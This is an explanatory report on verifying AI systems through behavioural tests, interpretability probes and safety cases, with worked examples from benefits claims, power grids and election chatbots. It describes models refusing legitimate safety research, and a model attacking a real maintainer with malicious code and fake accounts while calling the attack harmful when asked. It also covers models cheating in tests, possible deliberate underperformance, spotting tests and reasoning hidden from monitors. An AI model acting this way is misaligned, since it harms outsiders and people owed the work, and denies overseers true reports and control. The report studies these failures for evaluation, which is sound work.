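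They found no sabotage, since every flagged case they reviewed was a false alarm. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research meant to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. An open refusal, which is not itself sabotage, gives evaluators one less chance to see whether the model would have sabotaged the work.

Souly and colleagues checked how realistic the simulation was by testing whether the three Claude models could distinguish it from records of staff at the researchers' institute using a coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell them apart. The best was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often giving the sensitive, high-stakes situation as a reason. The researchers did not run these comparisons on GPT-5.

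Some of the models also suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility, but the institute could not read its reasoning.

A more realistic simulation can remove clues that it is a test, such as implausible tools, but not clues that come from the task itself. An opportunity to sabotage safety research, for example, is unusual even in real use. Souly and colleagues point out that this might not matter if the same tasks occurred in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. That is a reasonable reply, but it helps only if suspicion affects the model's behaviour in the same way in both settings.

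The study provides fairly good evidence against a common tendency to sabotage research in situations like these, but much weaker evidence against a rare or cautious one. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or in response to a trigger they did not try. They also tested a limited set of scenarios and only one kind of harm.

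One of the findings did carry over to real work. While preparing the study, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format their scenario descriptions, and it refused twice because the research involved deception. These refusals are only anecdotes, but they show that tests can reveal behaviour that also occurs outside them.

### Replaying an incident

The institute got much more worrying results from a cybersecurity test in July 2026. During a hacking exercise with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The model described its targets as part of the simulation. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*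 (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 test runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in October without an internet connection. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed language that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

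With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue with all 16, it pursued the attack in every run. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in three of them.

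This is strong evidence against relying on interviews. The benefits agency has to check its system's decisions, because the system could correctly answer that an unfamiliar payslip is not a reason to refuse a claim and still refuse claims that include one.

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack someone outside the exercise. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

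| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
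| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their reasoning suggests that they might behave very differently if an attack were easier. This is a practical example of Santos-Grueiro's point that good behaviour in a test can have more than one explanation. The models' written reasoning helps to distinguish between the explanations, but researchers have no sure way of checking it.

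The fall from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for later Anthropic models may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much each contributed, because the later models mentioned much more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2 per cent of runs.

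A model that believes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. The researchers nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated, and OpenAI has reported that its models said they were in a simulation during real work in 0.76 per cent of the internal traffic it examined.

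All these results come from hacking exercises, in which a model pursues a difficult goal through many steps. A system that sorts benefit claims one at a time has less opportunity to go wrong in this way, and there is little evidence that such systems behave differently when tested than in use. There would be more reason for concern if the agency later bought an agent that investigates suspected fraud, contacts employers and decides what to do next.

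### What tests of behaviour do establish

A failure in a test proves that the system can fail. In UK AISI's analysis of cheating during its cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. One such case refutes a vendor's claim that its model never cheats, but no number of honest runs could prove that claim. Similarly, if the benefits system refuses an eligible person in a test, the agency knows there is a fault to investigate, whatever caused it.

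If the system correctly decides a large set of new claims, it has the ability to decide claims of that kind. A poor result is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, because models can underperform deliberately. Deliberate underperformance is unlikely to be a problem for a benefits agency, but it matters to a government testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Tests can also measure how behaviour responds to a known change. The agency could blur some payslips, or change only the claimant's name, and see whether the decisions change. It could give two vendors' systems the same claims and compare the errors. A random sample still supports an upper limit on the error rate, as long as the system behaves the same way on similar claims once it is in use.

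Tests of behaviour may be enough for much of the agency's work. The agency needs to know how often the system will wrongly flag or refuse a claim, and it can learn this without a theory of the system's aims, especially if the system receives the same kind of input in testing as in use and can only flag, refuse or approve claims. If the system could also change payment records or send letters to landlords, the agency would need to know how the system would use those powers in situations no tester had thought of.

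## Can examining a model's internals supply the missing evidence?

Two systems that give the same answers in every test may still work differently inside, so examining their internals could in principle tell them apart. Researchers have found things inside language models that the outputs did not show. But nobody can yet inspect a large model and establish that it has no hidden aims, and few outside reviewers get the access they need to try.

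### What there is to examine

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers to produce an answer. Activations are one source of white-box evidence, alongside the model's parameters and training record.

| Evidence | What it is | What it could reveal at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small classifier that predicts one fact from the activations | Whether the activations separate genuine payslips from forged ones, even where the decisions do not |
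| Features and circuits | Patterns of activation that match a concept, and the calculations that connect them to the answer | Whether refusals depend on a claimant's nationality |
| Training record | The data, tasks and rewards that the developer used | Whether training rewarded the model for refusing claims |
| Written reasoning | Text that the model produces before its answer | A stated reason for a refusal, or a remark that the claim looks like a test |

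To build a probe, researchers collect activations from cases they can already label, such as honest and dishonest replies, and find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a borderline case of examining its internals. The reasoning is text that the model produces, but outsiders may need special access to see it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of Anthropic's research into how models work inside, counts reading it as a black-box method.

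### How many cases a probe needs

Srivastava, who calculated how badly tests of behaviour can miss a hidden trigger, also calculates how much a probe could help. The evaluator runs the probe on cases from actual use to estimate how common the trigger is there, and uses a second sample of test cases to estimate the harm with and without it. Each sample is large enough if its size m satisfies

m ≥ (18/(γ²·e²))·ln(12/η)

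Here e is the largest acceptable error in the estimate of average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is the acceptable chance of a larger error. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered cases it detects plus the share of other cases it correctly does not flag, minus 1. Guessing gives a γ of 0, and a probe that is right on 90 per cent of each group has a γ of 0.8. With a γ of 0.8 and both e and η at 0.05, the fraction is 11,250 and the logarithm is about 5.5, so about 62,000 cases in each sample are enough. Halving e would quadruple that number.

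The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the probe's error rates. Suppose this probe flags 26 per cent of claims. Since it should wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary claims, the corrected estimate is that (0.26 − 0.10)/0.8, or a fifth, of claims contain the trigger. But if the probe actually wrongly flags 26 per cent of ordinary claims, the agency would see the same result with no triggers at all. Measuring the error rates requires cases in which someone already knows the hidden state, which evaluators lack. They can build a model with a known trigger and measure the probe on that, though the probe may do worse on a model whose trigger arose in some other way.

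The evaluator also needs cases from actual use, which a trial run on incoming claims can approximate before deployment.

Even then, the formula gives results that are too optimistic when triggers are rare. If the trigger appears in 1 test case in 100,000, there is a better than even chance that a sample of 62,000 test cases will not include it, and the evaluator could not then estimate the harm it does. The agency could avoid this by scoring the harm in cases from actual use, but then about 740 randomly chosen cases would give the same precision without a probe. Probes are probably more useful for picking out suspicious cases than for estimating average harm.

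### What researchers have found inside models

Some of the best results concern deception. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of strategically deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But if 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 answers will flag about 10 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones. The benefits agency could review that many files in a year, but a company that handles millions of conversations a day would struggle to review all its flagged answers.

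In one blind exercise, teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with access to the data and to interpretability tools, which reveal how a model works inside, did much better than a team with neither. The exercise is therefore better evidence for broad access than for the tools alone.

Anthropic has looked for signs that its own models suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of an online summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports such signs in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of this awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are evidence of how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test, which no ordinary test could supply. The evidence is still indirect, since suppressing a signal may change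 other things too, and the detector may miss some awareness.

Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's replay, in which the model described an attack as harmful when asked and carried it out anyway.

Some of these tools are unreliable. One translates activations into sentences, and *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same online summary, warns that it may invent things. Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears repeatedly.

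### The 53-point gap

Critics of interpretability most readily cite a result from medicine. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weights model, detected 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Subtracting the first percentage from the AUROC gives a gap of 53 points between what the model represented and what it output.

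The researchers then tried to correct two small models' mistakes by adjusting their internals. The most successful method pushed Qwen's activations towards the pattern typical of hazards it had detected. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. The researchers also found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying the 20 strongest changed no decisions. In Steerling-8B, a model built around readable medical concepts, adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones.

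These failures are fairly convincing for models of this size, but the 53-point gap is much less reliable. An AUROC and a detection rate measure different things, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of interpreting Qwen's free-text answers raises its detection rate to 73 per cent, which would cut the gap to 25 points. The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients' messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would therefore have an AUROC of about 83 per cent.

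The study also supports a more modest use of probes. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. This would work even if nobody could correct the model by changing its internals.

Large research teams have also moved towards modest uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey says Anthropic has made a similar shift, partly because the company now needs these methods to investigate incidents.

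### Can written reasoning be trusted?

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it can omit what determined the answer. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites research by Chen and colleagues (2025), who gave reasoning models hints and found that the models' written reasoning often did not mention the hints they had used. The same gap affects developers' safety checks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's published safety assessments, points out that monitors of written reasoning miss anything that isn't in the text.

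Monitoring models through their written reasoning may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey takes this as a reason to develop monitors that examine activations directly.

Written reasoning is therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the benefits system writes that it refused a claim because of the claimant's nationality, the agency has good reason to stop using it. But if the system gives a lawful reason, nationality may still have affected the decision. The agency would learn more from a test that changes only the nationality.

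### Has this evidence decided a release?

Anthropic has used evidence from models' internals in assessing its releases. Its researchers experimented with interpretability methods as practical tools in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Before employees could use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, the company added a 24-hour check by a group that included interpretability researchers. The group found no coherent misaligned goals, according to *Section 4a* of the online summary, but the check missed the most concerning behaviours.

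Other evidence seems to have mattered more to the final decisions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much. Later in 2026, it raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Is understanding the internals necessary?

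*The Open-Box Fallacy* is named for the demand that officials understand a system's internals before they authorize it. The paper accepts that evidence about internals is useful, but argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorization.

On this view, understanding a model's internals is unnecessary when someone can check its outputs independently. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems by calculating an upper limit on their failure rate, without access to their internals. The benefits agency could do much the same with a random sample of claims. Understanding is also insufficient, because an agency could run a perfectly transparent system without monitoring it, hearing appeals or being able to withdraw it. The paper adds that access does not guarantee understanding, citing Jonas and Kording (2017), who made the point with a microprocessor.

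Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are sufficient for many properties, including bias, robustness and the presence of an ability. They disagree about claims that something is absent. A model with a hidden aim can pass the same tests as one without it, so internals may be the only evidence that could distinguish the two before use.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* largely concedes this. It says that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive aims, and that it is necessary where it is the only reliable one. It then cites the 53-point gap to argue that understanding a model does not give people control over it. But this is a weak answer when the decision is whether to authorize a system, because an official who learns of a hidden aim can refuse the system without knowing how to correct it.

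Some of the necessary evidence may not exist, and Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not mature enough to fill the gap alone. They propose a pilot that combines three kinds of evidence. A developer would supply a probe for the property being verified, show that disabling certain components removes the behaviour, and show that the internal pattern emerged during safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the analysis on secure hardware that keeps the parameters secret, apply pass marks that the developer cannot lower, and publish the result, pass or fail. They think some of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not feasible for models above 400 billion.

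The pilot would not show whether a model has hidden aims, however, because it covers only claims that a verifier can check on held-out cases, such as a claim that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A probe detects only what its builders knew to look for, and a developer might train a model to pass the probe without removing the problem. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

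No one can currently verify that a large model has no hidden aims. This matters far more for an agent with broad powers than for a system that only sorts claims.

### What outside reviewers can see

Probes require a model's activations, which vendors rarely share. Seth and Sankarapu write that voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025 gave evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an independent American organisation, access that was overwhelmingly behavioural.

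Reviewers sometimes don't examine the model at all. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal risk report. The reviewers could therefore judge whether the argument followed from the evidence, but they could not check the evidence. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

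Independent evaluators are starting to get more access. Jurkovic and colleagues began their work before Anthropic announced better access for such evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

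A buyer also has to know that the evaluators examined the same model it is using. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to confirm this. The benefits agency could avoid the problem by choosing an open-weights model, keeping a fixed copy and letting university researchers examine it. The researchers would still usually lack the training record, and the agency might have to accept a less capable model.

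## How is AI approved for infrastructure where failure is dangerous?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have long approved equipment that fails too rarely for testing to measure the failure rate. They look at how engineers developed the equipment, what backs it up and how similar equipment has performed. Backups and other methods of containing a failure work fairly well for AI, but methods that depend on inspecting a design do not, because a learned model has no design of the usual kind. Regulators are therefore most willing to accept AI where its failure would do little harm or where a conventional system can contain the failure.

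### How regulators approve what they cannot test enough

No test is long enough to show that flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators examine how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones and link every piece of code and every test to the requirement it serves. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code. Nobody can convert this evidence into a failure rate, but software developed this way has a good record.

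Engineers also assume that some parts will fail. The Airbus A320's flight controls use two types of computer with different processors and separately written software, so a single fault is less likely to disable both. Nuclear plants use one system to keep the reactor running steadily and a separate protection system to shut it down if a measurement such as pressure passes a limit. At Sizewell B in England, a second protection system that uses no software backs up the computerised one.

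This separation makes it practical to test for very rare failures. The rate of unprotected events is the number of times a year that the plant needs protection, multiplied by the chance that protection fails when needed. If a reactor passes a limit once a year and protection fails once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected event should happen about once in 10,000 years. Engineers can test the protection system on 30,000 simulated demands instead of having to observe a reactor for 30,000 years.

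Regulators use operating experience to extend permission gradually. In 1985 the FAA let suitable twin-engine airliners fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988, after the engines had proved reliable, it raised the limit to 180. A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence in one argument, which the regulator then examines.

### Why learned components fit badly

If a neural network finds the runway in camera images, engineers can require it to locate the runway to within a certain distance. But they can't divide that requirement among the network's parameters, because no identifiable group of them handles, for example, runways in rain. For the same reason, an inspector can't look for parameters that serve no requirement. Measuring how much of the program the tests run is also uninformative, because almost every image goes through the same calculations.

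The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts this. In a March 2024 concept paper, it set out a substitute called "learning assurance", which examines the data and the training process. The developer first defines the conditions that the component must handle, such as types of weather and runway. It must then show that its data represents those conditions, that the model performs well on new data and that small disturbances do not disrupt its performance. Ashmore and colleagues add that the results should be clear enough for engineers to trace a failure to its cause and fix it, which is difficult with a large network.

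Learning assurance is a reasonable substitute, but it depends heavily on the list of conditions the data must cover. If nobody thought to list low sun on a wet runway, the data can match the list perfectly and still include no images of it. An engineer reading conventional code might notice a missing case, but is less likely to notice that one kind of image is missing from a set of a million.

Backups need more thought too. Two copies of a network will make the same mistakes, so a useful backup has to work differently.

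### What EASA will approve

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has.

| Level | What the AI does | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Gives people information or helps them choose, while they make every decision and take every action | Open to approval project by project, if a failure would have limited effects |
| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it | The same |
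| 3A | Decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely | Draft guidance only |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a person | Draft guidance only |

A separate scale ranks aircraft software by how much harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). EASA said in 2024 that it would initially exclude levels A and B for networks that learn from labelled examples, and accept only level D for those that learn from unlabelled data. It could therefore reject a network that only advises pilots, because bad advice might cause a crash, yet accept one that acts automatically if its mistakes would do little harm.

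Engineers can sometimes develop a conventional item to a lower level because another item backs it up, but EASA does not yet allow this for items inside an AI component.

EASA is still developing its general rules for AI. It has handled individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a product that the general rules do not cover (EASA, 2023). In November 2025 it proposed its first general AI rules, for Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA opened its draft guidance for Level 3 for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

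The proposed rules would not let a safety-related system keep learning while in service. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers would retrain the model separately and introduce each new version through a controlled process. This keeps the system used in flight the same as the one that was approved.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that opaque systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Pilots have an interest in this position, but they are right that an overseer who cannot understand a system may be unable to correct it. EASA (2026) agrees that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, and wants regulators to ask whether that person could realistically do the task in an emergency.

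Approval at the higher levels may be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. Developers may well ask for approval much sooner, because AI has advanced quickly.

### The nuclear regulators' principles

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles titled *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The document is not binding, but it shows how the regulators are likely to reason. It classifies uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI works. Where a failure would be serious, much depends on whether someone can check the output in time. Engineers can spend weeks checking an AI system's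 suggestions for the design of a safety system, but they don't have that time when AI adjusts a reactor's controls from moment to moment.

The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, with several independent layers of defence. They suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that confidence in safety rests on the whole system. They also accept that AI can be worth some risk. For example, if it replaces people who handle radioactive material in a sealed glove box, the benefit of reducing their radiation dose may far outweigh the small risk that the AI damages the box.

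The regulators also write that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. Taken literally, this is too strong, because testing the component on a random sample of real cases can put an upper limit on its failure rate. But the most important cases in a nuclear plant are emergencies, and there are too few real ones to sample.

One of their examples shows how AI can cause danger without controlling anything dangerous. An AI system studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. Suppose a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If demands on it rise from one a year to five, the expected time between unprotected events falls from 10,000 years to 2,000. A review that covered only the turbine could miss this added risk.

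The discussion has continued since then, and in September 2026 NRC (2026), the American regulator, announced its seventh AI workshop.

### Guidance for other infrastructure

Power grids, water works and factories rely on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The main joint guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published it with seven other agencies, including those of Canada, Germany and the UK.

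The guidance's four principles are to understand AI's risks, to ask whether the job needs AI at all, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It also advises operators to test the AI away from live equipment, then on realistic hardware, and only then in production. They should send data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back into that network, and decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they return to a conventional system.

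CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They note that simpler predictive models typically work closer to the equipment, while language models are more common in business networks. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, but warn that a problem can grow before operators notice it. People who rely on the AI may also lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

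The guidance sets no maximum failure rate, and its worked example is fairly safe. A fictional company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the main risk the company identifies is replacing parts too early. A company that wanted AI advice on running a live grid would have to develop much more of the argument itself.

### A safety case for a grid adviser

Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid wants an AI adviser in its control room. The adviser recommends actions such as switching a line or changing a power station's output, and an operator decides whether to carry out each one. The adviser makes 20 recommendations a day, or 7,300 a year. A recommendation is harmful if following it would overload equipment or leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of one more line or power station.

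The top claim of the safety case is that operators will carry out a harmful recommendation less than once in 100 years on average. Five sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser rarely gives harmful advice | No harmful advice in 30,000 independent past and simulated situations | The test set may lack unusual storms or combinations of faults |
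| Operators reject harmful advice | Simulator sessions with planted errors | People are more alert in a simulator |
| The adviser cannot control equipment itself | A one-way data link, and proof or inspection of the software that enforces it | An engineer may add a connection during maintenance |
| Operators can manage without it | Regular shifts with the adviser switched off | Quiet shifts may not prepare them for an emergency |
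| The company will notice when conditions change | Monitoring that compares live data with the test data | New solar farms may change the grid too gradually to cause an alarm |

By the rule of three, the test on 30,000 situations shows that fewer than 1 recommendation in 10,000 is harmful, which could still mean 0.73 harmful recommendations a year. At that rate, operators could accept no more than 1 in 73 of the harmful recommendations if the system is to meet the top claim. The company could show that operators stay within this limit by planting about 220 such errors in simulator sessions, provided that operators caught every one.

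The operators are still the weakest safeguard. In the simulator they know some of the advice may be wrong, but in the control room they would see harmful advice less than once a year and have little reason to expect it. The nuclear regulators warn that people who come to trust such a system may stop being an effective backup. If operators accepted half of the harmful recommendations, they could carry one out about every three years.

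Boeing was overconfident in human backup when it assumed that 737 MAX pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a fault in software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

### What a conventional limiter changes

The company could add a conventional program, called a limiter, between the adviser and the operators. For each recommendation, the limiter would use standard power-flow equations to calculate the load on every line, immediately and after the loss of any one component. It would block the recommendation if any result exceeded a limit. Grid companies already make calculations like these. Engineers can write and trace requirements for the program in the usual way, and test it on thousands of deliberately harmful recommendations.

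Suppose these tests show that it lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000. The table compares what the company would need to show about the adviser if it assumed operators accept everything they see.

| | Without a limiter | With a limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable rate of harmful advice | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 730 |
| Faultless trials needed | 2.2 million | 2,190 |
| Time to collect them at 20 a day | 300 years | Less than 4 months |

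The limiter replaces an impossible test of the adviser with a practical one. The company could repeat the test when the vendor updated the model, and it would no longer need to understand how the model worked to support this claim.

But the calculation holds only if the limiter's failures are unrelated to the adviser's. If both rely on the same sensor, a fault in it could cause the adviser to recommend overloading a line and the limiter to calculate that the line has room. If the adviser gives ten harmful recommendations a year and one in 20 results from such a fault, a harmful recommendation gets past the limiter about every two years. So the most important thing to verify is whether the limiter has its own source of measurements.

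The limiter also can't help when the adviser fails to warn of trouble, because there is no recommendation to block. In August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise how serious the situation on their grid was becoming. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. The company using the adviser should therefore keep its conventional alarms and have operators continue to watch them.

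Finally, the limiter prevents only the harms its rules define. Advice could satisfy every limit now and still use up reserves the grid will need in the evening. The company could add a rule about reserves, but only if it anticipated the problem.

### Do safety cases persuade too easily?

The company that writes a safety case usually wants approval, so it looks for evidence that the system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

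The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated much of the work as paperwork.

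Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended making them shorter and focusing them on the risks. Other supporters want authors to state the strongest reasons why each claim might be false, as in the last column of the grid table. A regulator could also pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe.

These reforms should help with selective evidence, but less with dangers that neither side has thought of. Abandoning safety cases would not remove that problem, since the 737 MAX passed a conventional certification process. A safety case at least makes the assumptions easier for critics to find. In the grid example, a reader can see that the original argument depends on operators accepting no more than 1 in 73 harmful recommendations, and can question whether that is realistic.

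### Does the method transfer to general-purpose models?

A safety case starts from the system's purpose and operating conditions. A general-purpose language model has no fixed purpose, and people use it in conditions its developer never considered. EASA suggests regulators ask an applicant what its system should not be used for. A chatbot's developer could list some forbidden uses but would struggle to define the limits of the acceptable ones.

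The nuclear regulators see a risk even in small changes of use. If a vision model detects fires in an ordinary building, they would want it considered again before a plant used it in a room with safety equipment. An institution that adopts a general-purpose model is usually making a larger change.

A developer could try to write a safety case for the model itself, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, but this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. The developer could instead argue that the model has no harmful aims, but nobody can currently verify this. A third option is to rely on safeguards, such as a second model that monitors the first. This resembles the nuclear approach, but two language models may have learned the same weaknesses from similar data, and the monitor would also be difficult to verify.

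The method would transfer much better to a general-purpose language model that wrote the grid adviser's recommendations, as long as the limiter checked each one and the company kept its conventional alarms. This would be consistent with the advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC if the model never made the safety decision. The method works here because engineers can calculate whether a line will overload, but they have no comparable calculation for whether a public chatbot's answer to a voter's question is misleading.

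## Can an AI system's effect on public reasoning be tested in advance?

Suppose a state election office wants to put a chatbot on its website to explain ballot measures to voters. Before launch, the office can test what the chatbot writes and, with enough money, how talking to it changes people's views. But it cannot observe in advance how the state's public debate changes when half the voters consult the same chatbot.

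| Property | Test available before release | How far to trust the result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Check claims against official or expert sources | Far, for the topics and instructions tested |
| Even-handedness | Compare answers to opposing requests, or have people on both sides rate them | Only as far as people accept the definition of neutrality |
| Sycophancy | Attach different opinions to the same question and see whether the answer changes | Far for single answers, less for long conversations |
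| Persuasive power | Randomised experiment with a control group | Far for a conversation about politics, less for everyday use |
| Narrowing of the range of views | Compare the model's arguments with those of human writers | Far for the model's output, little for public debate |
| Loss of independent checking | Plant errors and count how many users catch | Little, because habits may take years to change |

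### Factual accuracy

The office can check the chatbot's answers against the official texts of ballot measures, and it has good reason to do so. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections.

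AI can do much of the fact-checking. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims from political conversations. On a sample, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy also depends on a chatbot's instructions. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The office therefore needs to test the finished chatbot, not just the underlying model.

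### Competing measures of political slant

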